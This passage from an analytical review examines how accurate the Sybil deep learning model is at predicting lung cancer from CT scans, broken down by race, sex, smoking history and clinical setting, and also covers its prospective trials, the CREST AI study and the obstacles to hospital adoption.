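Salahudeen and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy in Illinois to the results in Black patients, and they suspect bias in the training images. Their retraining makes the cause less clear. As they describe it, they kept Sybil's scores fixed and used the new patients to retrain only the step that combines those scores with clinical features. If this recovered much of the accuracy, part of the problem was in how the first version weighted its inputs rather than in Sybil's analysis of the images.

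How the team chose its cohort may also have lowered the AUC. They selected patients with a smoking history from electronic records and identified cancers from diagnosis codes, partly because 10% to 15% of the hospital's lung cancer patients have radiation without a biopsy. They assumed that patients without a code had no cancer, so a patient diagnosed at another hospital could count as a false alarm. They also counted different reconstructions of the same scan separately. Pasquinelli's cohort, with one baseline scan per person from a screening programme, is closer to how a clinic would use Sybil. Both groups drew patients from the same hospital over nearly the same years, so they could settle much of the disagreement by running Sybil alone on one agreed set of patients and publishing its AUC and calibration by race.

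The NLST data are not conclusive either. In Gaur and colleagues' sample, Sybil's one-year AUC was 0.84 for White participants and 0.83 for Black participants. At the 5.8% cut-off, which cleared 90% of all cancer-free scans, Sybil caught 59% of the cancers in White participants and 43% in Black participants. The sample included only 28 cancer scans from Black participants, and the confidence interval for the 43% figure runs from 24% to 63%.

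### Men and women

Neither of the two studies that compared Sybil's accuracy in men and women found it less accurate for women, even though about 60% of the NLST participants were men. Where the studies found a difference, Sybil was more accurate for women, but they disagree about when.

Simon and colleagues tested Sybil on 10,573 screening scans from 6,127 people at the two Boston hospitals. The one-year AUC was 0.89 for both sexes, but the six-year AUC was 0.88 for women (0.87 in the paper's abstract) and 0.79 for men (p = 0.009). The researchers suggest that lung cancer may progress more slowly in women, which would give Sybil more time to detect early signs, but they call the finding "hypothesis generating".

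That caution is justified. Only 217 scans had six years of complete follow-up. Simon and colleagues ran a separate test for each of the six years, and only the last was significant. A strict correction for six tests would require a p-value below 0.0083, and the year-six p-value was slightly higher. The women's AUC also rose from 0.84 at year five to 0.88 at year six, when accuracy normally declines. That rise looks more like chance than biology. The C-indices, which use the whole follow-up period, were close, at 0.83 for women and 0.81 for men.

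Gaur and colleagues found that Sybil's one-year predictions were more accurate for women than for men. On 5,911 NLST scans from outside Sybil's training set, the AUC was 0.88 for women (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.90) and 0.81 for men (0.78 to 0.84). At the 5.8% cut-off, Sybil caught 66% of the women's cancers and 53% of the men's. At a cut-off of 0.3%, it caught about 90% of cancers in each sex, but it also flagged 54% of cancer-free men and 44% of cancer-free women.

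The choice of scans may account for much of the disagreement. Every scan in Gaur and colleagues' sample had at least one nodule, and about 10% had cancer. In Boston, 18% of scans were in Lung-RADS category 1, which means no nodules or only clearly benign ones, and cancer followed 3.2% of scans. Including scans that are easy to tell apart from cancers raises the AUC and shrinks differences between groups. For example, suppose Sybil has an AUC of 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men on scans with nodules. If the number of cancer-free people in each group were doubled by adding people with clear lungs, all of whom Sybil ranked below every cancer, the AUCs would rise to 0.94 and 0.905, and the gap would fall from 0.07 to 0.035.

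The Boston scans were also newer, and the men and women in Boston had smoked similar amounts. Both had a median of 40 pack-years, compared with 55 for men and 46 for women in Gaur and colleagues' sample. But the age of the scans is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the original NLST test set came from the same trial as that sample and also showed no sex gap at one year. Chance may play a part too. The margin of error on the Boston comparison is about 0.06 either way, so it could have missed a real one-year gap nearly as large as the one in Gaur and colleagues' sample.

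Gaur and colleagues looked for medical reasons for the gap by comparing men and women with the same risk factors, such as smoking and work history. The gap remained in nearly every comparison, with height the exception. Among people of similar height, Sybil's AUC was still about 0.04 higher for women, but the difference was no longer significant. Height is hard to separate from sex in this sample, because 76% of the men but only 6% of the women were taller than 68 inches. The team does not accept height as a medical explanation, since it has no strong link to lung cancer.

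They suspect that Sybil has learned a shortcut based on body features. Venkadesh21, a deep learning model that analyses only the area around each nodule, had an AUC of 0.89 for both sexes on the same scans. The men's nodules were therefore not harder to judge, which supports the idea that the cause lies in Sybil.

False alarms also varied with education. At the 0.3% cut-off, Sybil correctly cleared 51% of cancer-free scans from people who had finished high school but only 36% from those who had not. People who had not finished high school were older, had smoked more, and were more likely to have large nodules, but none of these differences explained the gap.

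### Patients with persistent nodules

The hospital group that Li and colleagues studied consisted of 301 patients from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas whose nodules had not shrunk for at least three months. Of these, 62 (20.6%) received a lung cancer diagnosis during a median follow-up of 584 days. Sybil's one-year score had an AUC of 0.666 (95% confidence interval 0.597 to 0.740), and its C-index was 0.641. The median one-year score was 3.1% for patients who developed cancer and 1.1% for those who did not, but the two groups' scores overlapped substantially.

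The Brock model did about as well, with an AUC of 0.679 (0.595 to 0.763). This formula, which is behind the 6% threshold in the International Lung Screening Trial, uses a person's age, sex and family history, signs of emphysema, and the size, type, position, number and outline of the nodules. Brock, like Sybil, was poorly calibrated in this group. Nearly 39% of the patients with cancer had Brock scores below 10%, as did two-thirds of those without cancer. Li and colleagues then used the same kinds of information to fit a new formula to their own patients, and it reached an AUC of 0.729. They tested it on only 30% of the cohort, and the confidence interval (0.597 to 0.861) includes the results for both older models.

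Contrast dye explains little of Sybil's weak result. The AUC was 0.651 on scans with contrast and only slightly higher, at 0.688, on those without. Dye could affect Sybil's predictions because it contains iodine, which absorbs X-rays and brightens blood vessels and many nodules, so a harmless structure can have a brightness that was rare in the training scans.

The narrow range of patients probably matters more. Li and colleagues excluded nodules with a clearly benign pattern, such as calcified scars, and large or fast-growing lesions that strongly suggested cancer. A model would usually get both kinds right. The remaining patients were difficult enough to diagnose that doctors had kept monitoring them. Even a model that works well in screening would have a lower AUC in such a group.

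The timing of the diagnoses also makes the AUC of 0.666 look worse beside Sybil's other one-year AUCs. The one-year score appears to have been tested against all 62 cancers, but half of them were diagnosed more than 489 days after the nodule was first found. Sybil's two-year AUCs in screening, between 0.82 and 0.90, are a fairer comparison, though they are still far above 0.666.

Other methods are also less accurate outside screening. *Deep Learning Models for Predicting Malignancy Risk in CT-Detected Pulmonary Nodules*, a review that pooled earlier studies, reports that clinical formulas had an average AUC of 0.75 for nodules found in screening and 0.60 for nodules found by chance on other scans. For nodules found by chance, deep learning models averaged 0.74 and doctors 0.77.

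## People who have never smoked and prospective trials

The developers trained Sybil only on heavy smokers, but about a fifth of lung cancers worldwide occur in people who have never smoked. Each never-smoker's risk is low. Murphy, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Lung cancer In non-smokers*, report that 14 to 20 of every 100,000 non-smoking women and 4 to 13 of every 100,000 non-smoking men in the US develop lung cancer each year. They define a non-smoker as someone who has smoked fewer than 100 cigarettes.

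Sybil might still work in people who have never smoked, because it doesn't use smoking history and many tumours look much the same on a scan whether or not the patient smoked. But *Can Deep Learning Enhance Low-Dose Chest CT Assessment of Lung Cancer Risk?* (Hall, 2025) quotes Korean researchers who point to a biological difference. Cancers in people who smoked little or not at all more often appear as subsolid nodules, which are hazier than solid ones and often correspond to tumours with EGFR mutations. A model trained on heavy smokers may have had too few examples to learn the early signs of these cancers.

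Emphysema may help Sybil rank one heavy smoker above another, but few never-smokers have it, so their scans may offer little to distinguish high risk from low when no nodule is visible. Even if Sybil ranks never-smokers correctly, risk percentages that are accurate for heavy smokers could be too high for people whose underlying risk is much lower.

Sybil can only help never-smokers who already have a scan. US guidelines do not recommend scans for never-smokers, while Taiwan offers one every two years to selected high-risk groups of non-smokers, according to MDedge's *What drives lung cancer nonsmokers*. In East Asia, many people also choose to have an LDCT scan as part of a health check, whatever their smoking history. Most of the evidence on Sybil in never-smokers therefore comes from Taiwan and South Korea.

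Mass General reports that in the original Taiwanese test, at Chang Gung, Sybil performed similarly whether or not people had smoked. But it gives no separate AUC for never-smokers, and the published one-year AUC of 0.94 covers smokers and non-smokers together.

### Two Korean studies

Yeon Wook Kim, a pulmonologist at Seoul National University Bundang Hospital, and his colleagues presented a larger test in May 2025. They ran Sybil on the first scans of 21,087 people aged 50 to 80 who had sought screening on their own between 2009 and 2021. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI Predict Future Lung Cancer Risk from a Single CT Scan?* (2025) gives the results for the 11,098 never-smokers among them, who had 115 of the 257 cancers found within six years. Sybil's AUC for never-smokers was 0.86 at one year and 0.79 at six.

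Three months later, Lee, Chae and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *External Testing of a Deep Learning Model for Lung Cancer Risk*. They studied 18,057 people in the same age range who had scans at a single health-check centre between 2004 and 2021. Unlike Kim's team, they reported separate results for cancers already visible on the first scan and for future cancers, which were not.

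| | Kim's team | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21,087 | 18,057 |
| Cancers within six years | 257 | 92 |
| AUC for everyone | 0.86 at one year, 0.74 at six | 0.91 at one year, 0.74 at six |
| People who smoked little or never | 11,098 never-smokers, 115 cancers | 9,943 never- and light smokers, 41 cancers |
| AUC for that group | 0.86 at one year, 0.79 at six | 0.89 for visible cancers, 0.56 for future cancers |

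Among the 2,848 heavy smokers in Lee and colleagues' study, the AUC was 0.94 for visible cancers and 0.70 for future ones.

The two studies can look contradictory because Hall describes the 0.56 as Sybil's six-year accuracy in people with little or no smoking history. It is only the accuracy for future cancers, whereas Kim's 0.79 covers every cancer diagnosed within six years, including tumours that were visible from the start. Suppose that 70% of the cancers in Kim's never-smokers were visible on the first scan, and that Sybil ranked both kinds as well as it did in Lee's study. The combined AUC would be:

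(0.70 × 0.89) + (0.30 × 0.56) ≈ 0.79

The 70% is an assumption chosen to make the figures match, but it is plausible. Subsolid tumours often grow slowly, so doctors may diagnose one years after it first appears on a scan. In an example from Lee's study, reproduced by AuntMinnie, a 54-year-old man who smoked heavily had a 1.5 cm subsolid nodule, and Sybil gave him a one-year risk of 13.1% and a six-year risk of 31.2%. Two years later the nodule had grown to 2 cm and proved to be an adenocarcinoma. Sybil's prediction was correct, but the tumour was already present on the scan it scored. Slow growth could also explain why Sybil's six-year AUC in Kim's study was higher for never-smokers than for the whole group.

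Both studies are therefore consistent with Sybil detecting existing tumours well in never-smokers, but it may have little ability to predict new ones. Kim's team could test this by re-examining the first scans of its 115 never-smokers with cancer and reporting Sybil's results separately for tumours that were already visible and those that were not.

Lee's study had few cancers, so its estimates are imprecise. If half of the 41 cancers in never- and light smokers were future cancers, a standard formula gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.13 for the 0.56. The same assumption gives about ±0.17 for the 0.70 in heavy smokers, who had 24 cancers. The difference between 0.56 and 0.70 could easily be chance, but the gap between 0.89 and 0.56 is much harder to explain that way. Lee and colleagues also pooled never-smokers with light smokers, whose median history was two pack-years, so they did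 not measure Sybil's accuracy in never-smokers alone.

### What a high or low score would mean

When a disease is rare, even a model that ranks people well will flag many who never get it. Of the 9,943 people in Lee's study who had never smoked or had smoked lightly, 41 (0.4%) developed lung cancer within six years. If a clinic chose a cut-off that flagged the top 10% of scores and caught half of the cancers, it would flag about 990 people, of whom about 20 would develop cancer in that time.

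| | People | Cancers within six years | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 994 | About 20 | 2.1% |
| Not flagged | 8,949 | About 21 | 0.2% |

About 974 people would have a false alarm, or nearly 50 for each cancer caught. Many of the 20 cancers would probably be visible, and a radiologist might have reported them without Sybil. Sybil would therefore catch fewer than 20 cancers that a radiologist would have missed, and this is the number that matters to a clinic.

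In a group with a lower cancer rate, the model would flag more people for each cancer it caught. At the highest US rate that Murphy and colleagues give for non-smoking women, 9,943 people would have about 12 cancers in six years. The same cut-off would flag 994 people but catch only about six cancers.

A high score on a clear scan also gives a doctor no specific spot to examine or biopsy, though the doctor could order another scan sooner. Lee's team found that Sybil's attention maps did not reliably show the sites of cancers that were not yet visible.

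In the American Thoracic Society's *Deep Learning Can Predict Lung Cancer Risk from Single LDCT Scan* (2025), Kim also suggests that low Sybil scores could identify people who may benefit from stopping screening. That use depends on predicting future cancers, the ability that looked weakest in Lee's study. Most never-smokers would remain free of cancer whatever their score, because the group's cancer rate is low, so a low score might add little reassurance.

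### From accuracy to benefit

The main accuracy studies applied Sybil to scans whose outcomes were already known. No doctor acted on the scores, so the studies cannot show whether acting on them would have helped. A correct high score does not help a patient if the radiologist has already reported the tumour, if the patient does not return for another scan, or if the extra scan finds the cancer no earlier than the usual scan would have.

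A prospective trial can measure how outcomes change when clinics use Sybil's scores. The clearest design would randomly assign people who have just had a scan to usual follow-up or to follow-up guided by Sybil. Among people with clear scans and high scores, the Sybil group might return after six months and the usual follow-up group after a year.

Deaths from lung cancer are the most important outcome, but detecting a difference in them requires a very large trial. The NLST enrolled more than 53,000 people to detect a 20% reduction. Survival after diagnosis is easier to measure but misleading, because an earlier diagnosis lengthens the measured survival time even if the patient dies on the same date.

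Researchers can get an earlier answer from stage at diagnosis if they count late-stage cancers rather than rely on the percentage found early. Suppose usual care finds 10 early cancers and 10 late ones, while follow-up guided by Sybil finds 20 early and 10 late. The early share rises from 50% to 67%, but the same number of people have advanced disease. The 10 additional cancers might be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the patient, in which case treating them would expose people to surgery for no benefit.

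Overdiagnosis is a particular concern in never-smokers. AJMC, a health-care publication, reports that TALENT, a Taiwanese screening study of people who had never smoked, found cancer in 2.6% of participants, and that 96.5% of the cancers were at stage 0 or I. The detection rate was more than twice the NLST's 1.1%, even though the NLST enrolled heavy smokers. At the highest US rate for non-smoking women, it would take about 130 years to diagnose cancer in the same share of people. The Taiwanese participants may have had a higher risk, and a first scan picks up tumours that have accumulated over several years. Still, the gap is so wide that some of these cancers would probably never have caused symptoms.

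A harmless tumour counts as a cancer once a doctor diagnoses it, so giving that patient a high risk score raises Sybil's AUC. Kim told the American Thoracic Society that his team wants to improve the model's ability to predict deaths from lung cancer, which would be a better guide to who needs treatment.

A trial must also count the extra scans and biopsies that follow false alarms. Sobieski and colleagues found that ECG electrodes could raise Sybil's score, so some false alarms could have nothing to do with the lungs. If clinics use low scores to lengthen the time between scans, the trial should count the cancers that appear or advance during the longer wait. For example, suppose 10,000 people skip one yearly scan, and 20 of them have a cancer that the scan would have found. The trial would need to count how many of those cancers become harder to cure in the extra year, which an AUC does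 not measure.

Accuracy studies continue to appear. In *Validation of the Sybil Deep Learning Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Model* (2026), researchers in Hong Kong report an AUC of 0.87 in public hospital patients who had chest CT scans. They list calibration, prospective evaluation, further investigations and patient outcomes as remaining work.

### The CREST AI trial

Mary Pasquinelli's team at the University of Illinois Chicago has begun CREST AI (NCT07408531), a prospective study that aims to enrol 2,500 people aged 50 to 80. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *LUNG-07*, a copy of the study's registry entry, lists it as enrolling. The researchers do not randomly assign participants to the study's three cohorts.

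| Cohort | Who can join | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People eligible under the USPSTF rule | Routine LDCT scan, and participants see their Sybil score |
| 2 | Smokers and former smokers eligible only under wider criteria | Research LDCT scan, and participants see their Sybil score |
| 3 | People eligible under the USPSTF rule | Observation only, with no Sybil score disclosed |

People can qualify for Cohort 2 in two ways. The Potter criteria require 20 years of smoking, however light. The American Cancer Society criteria require 20 pack-years but set no limit on how long ago the person quit. Participants in the first two cohorts watch a two-minute video about Sybil, complete surveys, and can choose to give blood samples.

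The study description emphasises whether using Sybil is feasible and whether patients understand and accept their scores. These questions matter before clinics disclose scores routinely, because a person told that their six-year risk is 3% may not realise that about 97 in 100 people with that risk will not get cancer in that time. But the trial-listing site Syfrah (2026) lists patient comprehension as a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes are who qualifies under each set of criteria, how accurately Sybil predicts cancer in people eligible under the USPSTF rule, and whether blood markers improve predictions when combined with Sybil and the Brock model.

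CREST AI could show whether Sybil ranks risk accurately in people the current US rule excludes, such as long-term light smokers, but it will not show whether Sybil saves lives. Clinical outcomes are a secondary measure, and Cohorts 1 and 3 will be hard to compare because people who agree to see their scores may differ from those who do not. The registry entry also does not specify what doctors should do after a high or low score. In Pasquinelli's earlier study, 68 of 2,092 people developed cancer. The same rate would give about 80 cancers in CREST AI, too few to detect a realistic difference in deaths.

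The six-year predictions will also take time to check, because the study started in February 2026 and its first participants will not reach six years of follow-up until 2032. Primary completion is due in February 2028, and follow-up is due to end in February 2038.

The trial cannot show whether Sybil works in never-smokers, because all participants must have a smoking history. A suitable study would have to recruit in a place that already scans never-smokers, such as Taiwan or South Korea, or offer them scans as part of the research. Kim's team has said it is eager to run a prospective study in ordinary clinical practice.

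### The consortium and hospital use

CREST AI's lead investigator also helps lead the Sybil Implementation Consortium. According to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Sybil Implementation Consortium*, the group has 37 researchers at five institutions, and its principal investigators also include Regina Barzilay and Lecia Sequist, two of Sybil's developers. Its stated aims include changing screening policies to accommodate AI tools. AstraZeneca, which sells lung cancer drugs and could benefit if screening finds more cancers, supports the work. These ties are a good reason to want trials by researchers who have no stake in Sybil, though they don't make the consortium's results wrong.

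The consortium plans two prospective trials, CHEST Physician reports. One will enrol people with incidental nodules, which doctors find on scans taken for other reasons. This trial is more promising for never-smokers than CREST AI because it will cover a broad range of smoking histories. It will also be a hard test for Sybil, because the model's one-year AUC was only 0.67 when Li and colleagues tried it on hospital patients with persistent nodules.

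CHEST Physician also reports that Sybil has been "deployed" in 25 hospitals in 11 countries, but it describes the model as a research tool, so "deployed" does not necessarily mean that these hospitals use it to make treatment decisions. In May 2026, NBC Palm Springs' *The Future of Early Detection* said the consortium was working to integrate the model at more than 30 locations.

Sybil's code is free to download, but hospitals have found it hard to install. Florian Fintelmann told CHEST Physician that health systems find it harder to adopt tools that are free or have no commercial vendor behind them. Hospitals using Sybil must do much of the work that a vendor would normally help with, such as connecting the software to the image archive, fixing faults and answering security questions. William Mayfield, who directs lung screening at Wellstar Health System in Georgia, said installation there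 took more than a year. The consortium is writing a guide for other hospitals, and its website offers sample wording for applications to research ethics boards.

The lack of regulatory clearance is another obstacle. In an undated interview for Scripps News' *Artificial intelligence can predict lung cancer using one CT scan*, Fintelmann said his hospital had not implemented Sybil because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not cleared it. Hoodline's *Boston’s Sybil AI Claims It Can Spot Lung Cancer* (2026), a partly AI-written local news report, reported in May that Sybil was still not cleared for routine use. There is no sign that this had changed by early December.

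Commercial products have moved faster. In January, the FDA cleared RevealAI-Lung, which helps doctors assess suspicious lesions (FDA, 2026). It then cleared eyonis LCS, as *FDA Issues 510(k) Clearance for AI-Powered Lung Cancer Detection* reported in February (Hall, 2026), and qCT Lung, as *FDA Clears Chest CT AI Software* reported at the end of November (Hall, 2026). These tools assess nodules or cancers already present on a scan. In the 510(k) process, which RevealAI-Lung and eyonis LCS went through, the FDA decides whether a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Sybil's six-year forecast may be harder to match with an existing product. Clearance by this route would not require proof that Sybil reduces deaths, so it would not replace a trial.

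In January 2023, Mass General said that Sequist and her colleagues would open a prospective trial to see how Sybil complements radiologists' work. Community Jameel's *As more never smokers develop lung cancer, researchers test an AI model* later described a Sybil trial as due to begin "later this year". Nearly four years after the announcement, there is no sign of results or of a registered Sybil trial at the hospital.

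Mass General has a registered randomised trial of a different AI model, with a planned enrolment of 1,500. According to FindATrial's *AI analysis of chest X-rays*, the model estimates six-year lung cancer risk from chest X-rays, and the trial tests whether flagging high-risk people leads more of them to have a screening CT. The trial addresses who should get a scan, but like CREST AI, it includes only people who smoke or used to smoke.
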